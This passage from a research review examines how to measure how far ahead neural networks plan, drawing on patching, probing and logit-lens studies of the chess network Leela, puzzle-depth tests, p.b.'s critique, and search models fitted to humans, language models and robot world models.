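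Jenner told Filan about an unpublished pilot that more strongly suggests Leela compares alternative moves. In a few puzzles with two winning first moves, the team tracked Leela's evaluation of the position, which doesn't force moves to compete for probability. Blocking one winning move left the evaluation high, while blocking both lowered it, as if Leela were taking the better of the two. The pilot also shows how an intervention can miss a plan, since anyone who blocked only one line would have seen no effect and might have concluded that Leela had not considered it.

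### Effects that exaggerate the horizon

Patching can also make a square look important for the wrong reason. In the last layer, Cruz saw larger effects on squares outside the main line, usually the destinations of Leela's top moves in the altered position. Patching such a square gives a rival move a high score, which lowers the probability of the correct move without any look-ahead. If the fifth move happened to land there, the result would look like a horizon of four plies. Effects in the middle layers are safer evidence because Leela's choice of move is not yet fixed there.

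Repeated squares cause a similar problem. When the first and fifth moves share a target square, patching that square has a larger effect, but the first move alone could explain the increase.

Some interventions just damage the network. Jenner told Filan that subtracting a probe's direction from Leela's activations often makes it play worse, but so do random changes. When an intervention produces unnatural activations, it is harder to tell whether it has only done damage. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* reduces this problem in simple settings by keeping altered activations closer to natural ones, but offers no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* points out that researchers cannot easily check such a method on a real network, because they do not know which interventions work for the right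 reason.

Makelov and colleagues show how a patch can succeed through a route that the network does not normally use. Their example is a tiny network that copies its input *x* to its output. Its three hidden units hold *x*, 0 and *x*, and

output = 0 × (unit 1) + 2 × (unit 2) + 1 × (unit 3)

Only unit 3 carries the input to the output. Unit 1 varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while unit 2 can affect the output but is zero for every input. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the run on 5. The patch appears to have replaced the input, even though it didn't change unit 3.

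The same effect occurs in GPT-2 Small, on sentences where the model has to choose between two names. Patching one direction inside a layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, increased it by 8%. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers shrank the reduction to 13.5%.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that networks often spread information across units in this way, and that Makelov and colleagues' test also rejects good explanations. In the tiny network, patching unit 3 correctly changes the output from 1 to 5. But if researchers first remove the part of that direction that cannot affect the output, the patch raises the output only to 1.8, so even unit 3 fails the test.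 Wu and colleagues also note that the GPT-2 patch changed the model's answer in just 4.2% of cases, and they take this to mean that it failed to find any relevant structure.

Their objection weakens the test, but a problem remains for measuring horizons. The planning horizon depends on what influences the network's choice in ordinary play, so a pathway that becomes active only during a patch does not count. The chess experiments largely avoid this problem because they swap all 768 activations on a square. The risk would be much greater in a future study that searched for the direction with the greatest effect on the first move and labelled it "the fifth move". Such a study should at least compare that direction with a patch of the whole square.

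### When an effect gives a bound

A causal effect at step *n* gives a lower bound of *n* − 1 plies only if it is larger than the effect of an equally large control change and the intervention does not directly edit nearer steps or facts about the present board. Indirect changes to nearer steps do not invalidate the bound. If removing the fifth move makes the third look worse, which in turn makes the first less attractive, the fifth move has still influenced the present choice.

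By this standard, the evidence that Leela looks four plies ahead is fairly good. Patching the fifth move's square has a strong effect in the 11223 puzzles, and attention head L12H12 directly connects that square to the first move's square. The evidence for six plies is weaker because the effects are small and there are few puzzles. Neither bound is fully certain, since the patched squares may also contain information about the current board.

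A missing effect has too many possible causes to set an upper bound on how far ahead a network plans. Jenner guesses that the chess network Leela always looks ahead to some extent, but that simple rules are often enough to choose the move, so removing the look-ahead changes nothing. The size of an effect also depends on how much probability Leela gives the correct move before the intervention. Sandmann and colleagues found smaller effects in puzzles that Leela fails, where that probability is lower to begin with and can't fall as far.

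Cruz's results for 11234 show that an upper bound based on a missing effect can be far too low. Patching the fourth move's square has no significant effect, so a researcher who stopped there would put the horizon at two plies. But patching the fifth move's square has a moderate effect, which suggests a horizon of at least four plies.

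## What do puzzles that need a given search depth reveal?

Puzzles let researchers estimate how far ahead a network looks by observing which move it plays, whereas probes and interventions require them to find where the network stores a future move. If a network solves a puzzle that no search shallower than five plies can solve, it seems to have looked five plies deep. This inference can fail if the puzzle needs less depth than its label indicates or if the network found the answer by other means.

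### Needed depth depends on the scoring rule

Every search has to stop somewhere and score the positions it has reached. Let *h*(*s*) be the score that a fixed rule gives to position *s*, from the player's point of view. In chess, the rule might simply add up the values of the pieces. If *V*(*s*, *D*) is the value of a position after searching *D* more plies, then

*V*(*s*, 0) = *h*(*s*)

*V*(*s*, *D*) = the highest *V*(*s′*, *D* − 1) if the player is to move, or the lowest if the opponent is

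Here *s′* stands for each position that one more move can reach. A finished game is scored by its true result. Programmers call this procedure *minimax*. A puzzle's *needed depth* is the smallest *D* at which the right move scores higher than every alternative. A tie counts as a failure, because the search could pick the right move only by chance.

The search depth needed to solve the knight puzzle depends on the rule used to score positions. A rule that counts pieces needs a depth of three. If the rule also treats a position as won when the player to move has a rook that can check a trapped king along an open file, the position after Black's capture scores as a win, so a two-ply search finds the sacrifice. A rule that recognised the pattern before the capture would need only one ply.

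A counting game shows how large the effect can be. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With nine counters, the only winning move is to take one. A search that scores only finished games needs four plies to show that taking two or three loses. With 41 counters, it needs 20 plies. But the player to move always loses against good play when the pile is a multiple of four. A search that uses this fact as its scoring rule finds the winning move in one ply, however large the pile.

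A trained network may well have a better scoring rule than *h*, the one researchers used to label the puzzles. Solving a puzzle of needed depth *N* therefore shows a horizon of at least *N* − 1 only if the network has no rule of thumb that works better than *h* on that puzzle. Counting pieces is surely too crude an *h* for Leela. A fairer label would use the network's own value output as *h*, although the layers that produce the move could still contain knowledge that the value output lacks.

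Easy puzzles can lead researchers to underestimate planning depth. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* sorted gem-collecting problems by the minimum search depth they required, from 1 to 8, and compared people's first plans with those of planners that searched to each depth. In every group, the planner that searched exactly as deep as the problems required was most often the best match. Anyone who had used only the depth-three problems would have concluded that people plan three steps ahead.

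### Passing deep puzzles without looking ahead

The obvious measure of a Rubik's Cube's depth is the smallest number of turns that solves it. *CubeBench* (2025) tested language-model agents on cubes sorted by this measure. The best agents of the time, such as one built on GPT-5, did well at depths 1 to 4 in the easiest setting, but every agent failed every cube at depth 8. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the maximum depth the best agents could solve was somewhere from 4 to 7.

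However, *CubeBench* describes rare cases in which an agent gave up searching and switched to the beginner's method, a set of move sequences that people memorise. Which sequence to use depends only on the cube's current pattern. An agent that followed this method without mistakes would solve cubes of any depth while planning little further than the current sequence.

Luck can have a similar effect. If a network narrows every puzzle to three natural-looking moves and then picks one at random, it will solve a third of the puzzles at every depth. Researchers therefore need to know how often a player with little or no look-ahead solves the same puzzles.

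Solution length is a worse label for a puzzle than the search depth it requires, because a long solution can begin with an obvious move. A Sokoban level with one box at the end of a long corridor may take thirty steps, but an agent that always walks towards the nearest box will solve it.

### A corridor that the agent can block

Bush and colleagues avoided much of this trouble by building levels around a tempting mistake. They used the same layout as in the levels where they steered the agent into a corridor. Pushing the near box straight onto its target seals off the box at the far end, so the agent has to push the near box aside first. This time they systematically varied the corridor's length and did not intervene.

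They gave each design a corridor of 2, 6, 10 or 14 squares, then rotated and reflected the levels to get 80 of each length. They also varied the number of thinking steps before the agent could move.

| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half the levels |
|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 |
| 6 squares | 1 |
| 10 squares | 2 |
| 14 squares | 3 |

(The paper's text gives the second length as 4 at one point, but its description of the levels gives 6.)

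Each extra thinking step therefore lets the network handle a corridor about four squares longer. This estimate is rough because the researchers tested only four corridor lengths and only whole numbers of thinking steps. If the rate is constant, any rate from about 2.7 to 6 squares per step would produce the same table.

The corridor levels give clearer evidence than ordinary levels sorted by solution length, because longer ordinary levels also tend to differ in how many boxes are in the way and how natural the first move looks. In the corridor levels, the agent faces much the same choice every time, and the immediate reward favours the wrong push at every length. A rule such as "push a box onto a target when you can" therefore always fails. An agent could succeed at every length by following a rule such as "never block a corridor entrance", but it would then have no reason to need more time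 for longer corridors.

A cleverer shortcut might still fit the results: the network could pass a signal from square to square along the corridor that means only that there is more to do further in. That signal would also take longer to arrive from further away, and the agent would need no detailed route. The plans that Bush and colleagues decoded from the agent make this less likely. In five levels with 14-square corridors, which the agent fails without thinking steps, the decoded plan at first has the agent stepping straight into the near box. Over the following steps, a planned path grows backwards from the far end of the corridor. When the path reaches the entrance, the plan for the near box changes, and the agent pushes the box aside. These examples show a route forming rather than just a signal spreading, but five chosen examples can't show how often this happens.

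If that is how the agent usually solves these levels, its first push depends on steps about 14 moves away, and its planning horizon is at least that long after three thinking steps. The horizon could be longer, since the researchers did not test longer corridors. A useful further control would be a copy of each level with nothing at the far end, where the straight push is correct. An agent that simply avoids corridors would fail these copies.

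*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) controls depth similarly, using graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. A transformer is given a start and a goal and has to choose the next point on a path between them. In the star-shaped graphs, several spokes of equal length lead away from the start, and only one ends at the goal. The first points on the spokes look alike, so the transformer has to trace the links between the goal and the start.

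The study also found that randomly generated graphs make poor training data, because the chance that a graph needs a deep search falls exponentially with depth. A network trained on graphs with an even spread of depths up to 12 solved those almost perfectly and also handled depths 13 and 14, but no deeper. The maximum depth of 14 may therefore reflect the network's training examples as well as any limit on how far such a network could search.

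### Do composed chess problems show that Leela does not search?

*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, which p.b. posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2024, makes the most direct use of deep puzzles against the claim that Leela looks ahead. In earlier comments on Jenner's post, p.b. had argued that Leela might have learned patterns that span several moves. Such patterns should often fail in unusual positions, where a search algorithm would still work.

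To test this, p.b. collected 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Composers usually design such problems to be hard to guess, and the positions look unlike those in normal games. After removing problems with invented rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish, p.b. had 54,424 left. In many of these, the solution was the fastest of several wins, which Leela was never trained to find. Only 1,895 had a single winning move, and 1,274 of those were forced checkmates in fewer than ten moves.

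Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems. p.b. then looked for signs that it had seen why the move won:

- **Accuracy by depth.** People and search programs find longer mates harder. Leela solved the longer ones *more* often.
- **Confidence.** A network that has seen a forced mate should predict a win. In the mates it solved, Leela gave White about a 40% chance of winning, whatever the length. In those it missed, it gave about 30%.
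- **Material.** When White was far behind in pieces, Leela's average winning probability fell to about zero, even in problems where it had picked the winning move.

p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation cannot account for a substantial part of Leela's skill at puzzles. The post also concedes that the results fit a mixture of mostly pattern recognition and occasional look-ahead, and that a clear proof would require control over the training data or much better interpretability methods.

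The accuracy result is the weakest of the three. p.b. suggests that short mates have more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer later moves in which to put anything clever. If so, the longer problems in this collection tend to be easier, and accuracy would rise with length whether or not Leela looks ahead. A co-author of the criticised paper made the related point that the problems may be so hard that Leela often gets the first move right by luck, because the move looks natural, without having calculated why it wins. The co-author said that, for this reason, the paper's own puzzle set excluded puzzles whose first move a much weaker network could find.

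p.b. had considered such a filter but expected an objection to it. Choosing puzzles that defeat a small transformer, and then showing that a larger one also struggles, might prove only that the puzzles are hard for transformers.

Leela's confidence stayed flat as the mates got longer, and this result is harder to dismiss. A mate in two takes three plies and a mate in three takes five, both within the range that the patching experiments suggest. A mate in nine takes 17, and nobody has claimed that Leela can look that far ahead. If Leela regularly looked ahead to the short mates, its confidence should have been high for those and lower for the long ones.

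However, averages can hide a minority of clear cases. Suppose Leela gave a 100% chance of winning whenever it detected the mate, and 30% otherwise, as in the problems it missed. An average of 40% would then mean that it detected the mate in about one in seven of the problems it solved. p.b. found no large difference between the two distributions of winning probabilities, but such a small group might not produce one.

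The test also assumes that Leela's value output reflects what its policy has computed, which may not hold. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) examined AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that Leela imitates, on games small enough to check every position. In some positions, the policy picked a winning move while the value output predicted a loss. The value errors were largest in positions that AlphaZero had rarely or never encountered in training, and composed chess problems contain many such positions. p.b.'s results are therefore evidence against Leela having a general search procedure, but much weaker evidence against it looking a few plies ahead in positions like those it trained on.

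By the end of the exchange, p.b. and the paper's author disagreed less than the post's title suggests. The author thought it quite plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead, and that most of its parameters store knowledge and patterns. They still disagreed about whether there is a clear line between pattern recognition and search. p.b. expected that once a network finds a real search algorithm during training, it can discard much of its stored knowledge, and doubted that Leela had reached that turning point. The author saw no such turning point, because a network would start to store less knowledge as soon as it did anything more general than looking up memorised positions.

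p.b. also proposed retraining Leela on *help mates*, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. A general look-ahead procedure should transfer to them better than patterns learned from normal play. The author agreed that Leela would probably learn them faster than a new network would, but expected most of the advantage to come from something closer to pattern recognition. The experiment might therefore not settle much.

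### Fitting a search model to a player's moves

Psychologists face the same problem with people, whose brain activity they can't read in as much detail. One solution is to build a simple game-playing program with an adjustable search, tune it until it makes the same choices as the person, and measure how far ahead it looks. This method uses every move, including the mistakes, and doesn't require labeling puzzles by depth.

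van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, did this for a version of four-in-a-row on a board of 4 by 9 squares. Their model works in five steps:

1. Score a position by counting features, such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth, and multiplying each count by a weight.
2. Extend the most promising line by trying the possible next moves, and drop those that score badly.
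3. Pass the new scores back towards the present position by minimax, then extend whichever line now looks best.
4. Add random noise to the scores and overlook some features at random, to imitate human lapses.
5. Stop after a variable number of rounds and play the best move found.

The researchers fitted the feature weights, noise, lapse rate, pruning and search size separately for each person. The fitted models predicted 40.8% of the moves not used in fitting. They also predicted, less accurately, how long people took and where on the board they looked. The researchers defined planning depth as the length of the principal variation in the fitted model's search. In one experiment, 30 people played over five sessions, and their estimated depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session.

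The estimates of 4 to 6 plies are probably too high. Noise accumulates along each line, so the model plans its later moves only loosely. It also stops searching at random, so it often continues after its decision is settled. When van Opheusden and colleagues let it stop once its choice was unlikely to change, the estimated depth fell. A player's moves are not enough to determine the right stopping threshold, and therefore the exact depth. However, the estimated depth still rose with practice across a range of thresholds.

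The depth estimate also depends on the scoring rule. If a person recognises a winning pattern that is missing from the model's list of features, the model may need a deeper search to make the same move. Van Opheusden and colleagues showed that the fit can separate depth from the weights of listed features, but they acknowledge that nobody can rule out unlisted ones. This would be a serious obstacle to fitting such a model to Leela, which has probably learned far more patterns than anyone could list.

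A fitted depth can also vary within a game. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modelled people who were new to a game. In the 2025 preprint of that study, a model that searched three plies fitted them slightly worse than one that searched a single ply, but the difference largely disappeared towards the end of games, when there are fewer moves to consider and the outcome is easier to see.

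### Language models at four-in-a-row

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) have since applied the method to language models in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. They ran a four-in-a-row tournament among 27 models, mostly from 2025, and had the full written reasoning for 14 of them, a total of 9,696 traces. Another language model turned each trace into a tree of the moves considered. Van Opheusden and colleagues had to infer the tree from the moves played, but here the traces recorded the search, so the researchers only had to find out how the tree affected the choice of move.

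They used a scoring rule *h* much like the one for people and gave each position in a tree the value

*V*(*s*) = (1 − *γ*) *h*(*s*) + *γ* × (the best *V* among the next positions, for whoever is to move)

The last positions in the tree get the value *h*. If *γ* is 1, this is ordinary minimax over the whole tree. If *γ* is 0, only the position right after the player's own move counts. For all 13 models with enough usable data, the best-fitting *γ* was close to zero. On turns where only one of the two extremes predicted the move, the one-ply version (*γ* = 0) was right 1,236 times and the full-tree version (*γ* = 1) was right 512 times.

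Chen and colleagues then edited the reasoning of three models and let them choose a move again. When everything about the originally chosen move was removed, the three models changed their choice in 32%, 39% and 60% of turns. Putting back only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate consequences reduced these figures to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper analysis as well lowered them by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

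The models wrote out lines several plies deep but seemed to choose moves almost as if they had not. The label "myopic" slightly overstates how short-sighted they were, because the scoring rule includes some look-ahead. If the opponent has three in a row with room for a fourth after the player's move, the opponent can win on the next ply. A one-ply search that penalises such threats therefore makes many of the same choices as a two-ply search that scores only finished games. The models that weighted the opponent's threats more heavily also won more often.

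The editing experiment also has a gap, because a paragraph about a move's immediate consequences may include a verdict, such as "this looks strong", that the model reached by working through the deeper lines. Restoring that paragraph would restore the conclusion without the analysis behind it. A better test would be to rewrite the deep lines so that they lead to the opposite verdict, remove any stated verdicts, and check whether the model's choice changes.

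A small *γ* also doesn't put an upper bound on the models' planning horizon, because it describes only how they used their written analysis. The horizon also includes whatever they compute within a forward pass and never write down. The traces' maximum depth averaged between 1.0 and 3.5 plies, depending on the model, below the 4 to 6 plies estimated for people. These figures are hard to compare because the models' depth is based on moves they mentioned, while the human estimate is based on a hidden search that researchers inferred. Chen and colleagues also advise caution about the comparison.

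### Ranking an expert's actions

A related test applies to robots that plan with a *world model*, a network that predicts the result of an action. A separate planning program proposes sequences of actions, the world model predicts their outcomes, and the program picks the sequence predicted to get closest to the goal. The search is therefore explicit, and the test measures how distant a goal it can still plan for.

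Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested this on simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer. They paused an expert demonstration partway through and took the expert's next five steps, along with 100 random sequences of the same length. The world model predicted the outcome of each sequence. The target was what the robot would see *L* steps later in the demonstration. Each sequence got the score

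*J* = the smallest value of 1 − cos(*ẑ_k*, *z_L*) over its five predicted steps

Here *ẑ_k* is the predicted state after *k* steps, and *z_L* is the target, both as lists of activations. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a low score means the robot gets close to the target. If the world model is useful at that distance, the expert's actions should score lower than most random ones. The researchers define the *plannable range* as the largest tested *L* at which, on average, no more than 10% of random sequences beat the expert.

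They compared five world models, each built on a different pretrained vision network. Averaged over four tasks involving doors and drawers, the range was 10 steps for the best model and 5 for the worst. The expert typically needed about 33 steps to finish a task, but that figure comes from the full set of 16 tasks. When the researchers measured the range for each of the 16 separately, six reached 20 steps, the largest distance tested, so the ranges for those tasks may be longer. They tested no distances between 10 and 20, so a measured range of 10 could be anything up to 19.

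The 10-step figure also depends on how far the model predicts. For one version of the best model, the table shows the share of random sequences that beat the expert, where chance is 50%.

| Steps predicted | Target 5 steps away | Target 10 steps away | Target 20 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 5.2% | 32.9% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 15.7% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the predictions extend as far as the target, the range is at least 20 steps, again the largest distance tested. The weakness with five-step predictions therefore comes mainly from the scoring rule, which has to estimate from a position well short of the target whether the robot is on course. Alrasheed and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the world model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly. With five-step predictions, the planner's success rate still fell from 92% to 41% when the target's distance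 increased from 5 to 20 steps.

Distance to the target can even be misleading. An arm sometimes has to move away from an object to get into position, and a rule that rewards closeness penalises that move. In a drawer-closing task with the target 20 steps away, about 75% of the random sequences scored better than the expert when the model predicted only five steps, and none did when it predicted all 20.

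## Can a network fail a puzzle it has solved internally?

A puzzle test counts a wrong move as a failure, whatever the network computed before choosing it. In the November 2026 version of *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann and colleagues describe 8,648 puzzles that they call *forgotten*. In each one, the right first move had the highest probability at an earlier layer of Leela, but the network's output favours a wrong move.

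### Reading a move from a middle layer

To find them, they used the *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*. A transformer turns its last layer's activations into probabilities with a fixed final step. The logit lens applies that step to an earlier layer's activations, which gives a rough idea of what the network would output if it stopped there. In one of the post's examples, GPT-2 has to continue "We train GPT-3, an aut". The most likely continuation is "autoreceptor" in the early layers and "autoregressive" in the later ones.

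This can work because each layer adds to the activations it receives instead of replacing them, so their format tends to change slowly. But a middle layer may not use the output's format. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method fails on some language models, and trains a translator for each layer instead. Sandmann and colleagues point out that because each translator learns to reproduce the final output, its training penalises the disagreements with that output that they were looking for.

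They kept the untrained version but had to adapt it, because Leela rescales its activations after every step. If *h* is the list of activations, *f* is what an attention or feed-forward step contributes, *α* is a constant and *N* is the rescaling, then each step computes

*h_next* = *N*(*α* × *h* + *f*(*h*))

A middle layer's activations have not yet gone through the later rescalings, so the output step can't read them properly. To examine a layer, the researchers set *f* to zero in every later layer and kept the rescaling:

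*h_next* = *N*(*α* × *h*)

They also removed the constants that the later layers normally add. Keeping the constants that belong to the rescaling changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

The resulting policies play real, if weak, chess. In a tournament, the policy read after layer 11 rated 1117, the one after layer 13 rated 1670, and the full network 2268. (The numbering starts at 0, so layer 13 is the last but one.)

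### Winning moves that disappear

The filters for the forgotten puzzles resemble those of Jenner and colleagues, with a few changes. The weak network must give the first move a probability below 5%, and the requirement that Leela give a move more than 50% applies only to the player's later moves. About 46% of the puzzles end in checkmate, and roughly half of those are mates in two, for which a horizon of two plies is enough.

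In the main example, Black can force checkmate by capturing on f1 with the queen. The table follows four queen moves through the network:

| Queen move | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes on f1 (wins) | 45.7% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Takes on h2 | 23.8% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Retreats to c8 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
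| Retreats to d7 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

Leela's first choice is the retreat to c8, which Stockfish rates as almost five pawns worse than an equal position. Two layers before the output, the probability of that retreat is about 0.1%.

Other cases are much closer. In a different mate-in-two puzzle, the output gives the winning queen sacrifice 35.99% and a pawn move 36.12%. Both puzzles count as forgotten because the definition depends only on which move ranks first. Four other Leela networks of different sizes also have forgotten puzzles.

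### Look-ahead in puzzles that Leela fails

Leela might fail these puzzles because its look-ahead breaks down. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by repeating the patching, attention and probing experiments that Jenner and colleagues had run on solved puzzles.

Patching needed a new rule for the altered position because the original required it to push the right move's probability below 10%, and in many forgotten puzzles that probability is already below 10%. The new rule required the move's log odds to fall by at least 1.0. Swapping activations on the third move's square then had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, as it does in solved puzzles. The effect shrank after layer 11, when the information moves to the first move's square.

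To count how many puzzles show look-ahead, the researchers compared this effect with the effect of patching a random square. They counted a puzzle if this effect exceeded the 95th percentile of the random effects, which a random square would do about 5% of the time. Of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for patching, 85.9% exceeded this threshold. For lines longer than three plies, the measure also included the squares of later moves and took the largest effect, so it doesn't always isolate the third move.

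The attention head L12H12 also behaves much as before. Removing its single attention entry from the third move's square to the first move's square lowers the right move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. In 61.6% of them, removing this entry lowers the log odds more than removing the head's other 4,095 entries together.

In the puzzle with the capture on f1, removing the entry lowers the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The odds fall from about 1:16 to about 1:97, a log-odds reduction of 1.79. Information about the rest of the line was therefore still raising the winning move's probability in the final output, but not enough for Leela to play it.

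On the forgotten set, probes decode the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on the solved puzzles. Part of the gap probably comes from the puzzles, because probes on a randomly initialised network also do worse on the forgotten set. That set is also only about a third as large, which leaves less training data. The researchers also help the probes by supplying the square of the right first move, which Leela doesn't choose. The 79% accuracy therefore shows that the activations contain the continuation of the winning line, but not that Leela had singled out that line.

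### A late preference for safe moves

In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the right first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice. Leela instead plays a quiet move in 68.3% of forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues propose that the last layers favour safe play strongly enough to override the solution.

They measured this preference with the handwritten scoring terms of an old version of Stockfish, such as one for threats against the player's pieces. Let *c* be one of these terms, *c*(now) its value in the present position and *c*(*m*) its value after move *m*. A layer's preference for *c* is

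the sum over all legal moves of P(*m*) × (*c*(*m*) − *c*(now))

where P(*m*) is the probability the logit lens gives to the move at that layer. Suppose a layer gives 60% to a sacrifice that lowers king safety by half a pawn, and 40% to a quiet move that raises it by a fifth. The preference is 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 0.2 = −0.22 pawns. Over 10,000 positions from games between computer engines, the early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the late layers put increasing weight on protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

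A shift in the same layers could be a coincidence, so the researchers tested it by steering against it. They calculated the direction in activation space that most increases the output's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, averaged over ordinary positions. At layer 13, they then moved the activations on all 64 squares in the opposite direction by half the activations' average length. They chose the layer and strength using a general set of 10,000 puzzles. Steering recovered 71.7% of the puzzles in the separate forgotten set.

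The results on the general set complicate the explanation. Steering raised the share of puzzles solved there from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 gained and 129 lost. It recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These percentages imply that about 280 of the 519 gains were forgotten puzzles and about 240 were puzzles no layer had solved. If steering only uncovered solutions that some layer had already ranked first, it would have solved none of those 240.

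In those 240 puzzles, look-ahead may have supported the right move without ever ranking it first. If so, weakening the preference for safety would help there too. Alternatively, steering may make Leela more aggressive everywhere. Puzzle solutions are mostly aggressive moves, so a network that attacked more often would solve more puzzles even if it calculated no better.

Sandmann and colleagues tested part of this second explanation. The Stockfish terms that best distinguish captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves tend to steer better, but the correlation with recovery of forgotten puzzles is only 0.45. Three of the four safety-related terms steer clearly better than their link to these move types predicts. Random directions of the same size do much worse.

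Steering Leela at layer 2 towards attacks on the enemy king recovered 240 forgotten puzzles from the general set, but barely changed the right move's probability in the middle layers. About three quarters of the gain in log odds appeared in the final layer. In these puzzles, steering seems to weaken the override rather than produce a better solution earlier in the network.

Positions in which the tempting sacrifice fails would directly test whether steering helps Leela act on what it has computed. If it does, steering should increase correct sacrifices much more than bad ones. Steering made Leela fail 129 of the puzzles it had solved, about 1.5%, so it does some harm, but puzzles contain too few bad sacrifices to measure how much.

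### What training would have asked for

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether Leela's tendency to choose safe moves comes from the search it was trained to imitate. They ran that search on every forgotten puzzle, and it visited the right move most often in 99.4% of them, with an average of 93.1% of the visits. In 77.5% of the puzzles, layer 13 was closer than the final output to the search's distribution of visits, which is Leela's training target. Training would therefore have penalised the override if these positions had come up. They probably never did, and a tendency to play safe that works in ordinary games may carry over to them.

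Leela's value output might seem to contradict the claim that Leela has solved these puzzles by finding a forced win. On average, it gives the player a 21.6% chance of winning the forgotten puzzles and a 36.3% chance of losing. In the f1 puzzle, the figures are 1.4% and 96.0%.

The answer may be that the value output predicts how the game will go if Leela chooses the moves. For a player with a fixed policy,

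value now = the sum over all legal moves of P(*m*) × (value after *m*)

A player who rarely finds the only winning move in a position has little chance of winning from it. When the researchers calculated the right-hand side by running Leela on the position after each legal move, they got a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the direct prediction of 21.6%. More than half of the 23.0% came from the winning move. We would therefore expect a low value if the last layers override the solution, but also if Leela had never found it.

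The value output is much more accurate after the right move. In the f1 puzzle, it gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture and at most 0.3% after any other move. A one-ply search that scored positions with this output would find the checkmate. By that measure, the puzzle requires a search depth of one, but Leela still fails it.

### Could the middle layers be guessing?

A puzzle the network fails counts as forgotten if the right move ranks first at even one earlier layer, so some will qualify by luck. Suppose a network makes five independent guesses before its output, each with a 10% chance of being right. At least one guess will be right in about 41% of puzzles. The top-ranked move can also change often between layers. In one puzzle that Leela solves, the winning knight move first ranks top at layer 6, but a queen check replaces it at layer 9. The knight move returns to the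 top at layer 11, a rook move replaces it at layer 12, and it is top again at layer 13.

A shallow rule could also be enough. In the f1 puzzle, the winning capture already leads at layer 0, where little look-ahead can have happened. Four queen captures share about 98% of the probability there, which suggests that the network favors captures in general. The later layers are more convincing because the network separates a good capture from a bad one. Between layers 11 and 12, the winning capture rises from 60% to 88% while the capture on h2 falls from 23% to 3%.

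As with the solved puzzles, filtering with the weak network can't exclude every such rule of thumb. Finding look-ahead in 85.9% of the puzzles doesn't settle the matter either, because the network could compute the third move while a rule of thumb ranks the first move highest.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore tested whether the right move's lead depends on look-ahead. They took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move ranked first at layer 13, removed connections between squares, and counted how often the move lost its lead at that layer. Cruz had linked the second head in the table, L13H3, to look-ahead.

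| Entries removed | Right move loses the lead |
|---|---|
| Third move's square to first's, in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 others in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The strongest other entry in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| Third move's square to first's, in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The strongest other entry in each of the two heads | 7.5% |

The increase from 29.9% to 44.4% shows that L13H3 partly serves as a backup for L12H12. The same information can probably reach the first move's square by other routes too, so the true share that depends on look-ahead may be higher than 44.4%.

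This answers the objection for a minority of the forgotten puzzles. The right move ranks first at layer 13 in only 3,781 of the 8,648. Among these, the right move loses its lead in 32.2% of cases when both entries are removed, compared with 8.4% for the control, a difference of about 900 puzzles. In the other 4,867, the right move led only at some earlier layer, and many of those leads may be due to luck or a shallow rule. But 900 cases are enough to show that look-ahead can put the right move first and the output can still be wrong.

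### Why a failed puzzle does not cap the horizon

A network can fail a puzzle of depth three even though it has looked two plies ahead, so the depth at which it starts failing is not an upper bound on its horizon. Suppose a network follows the winning line to its end in 80% of puzzles at some depth, but its last layer overrides the result in half of those. If it solves no others, its score is 40%. An experimenter who required a score of 50% would wrongly conclude that the network can't look that far.

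Whether the horizon in a forgotten puzzle is two plies depends on what counts as the network's choice. In the f1 puzzle, removing the attention entry does not change the move Leela plays, because the winning capture already had a much lower probability than that move. But it does change the probabilities. Sampling moves from Leela's policy would find the checkmate almost six times as often with the entry as without it. The third move therefore influences the choice if "choice" means those probabilities, but if it means only the top move, this intervention shows no influence in this position.

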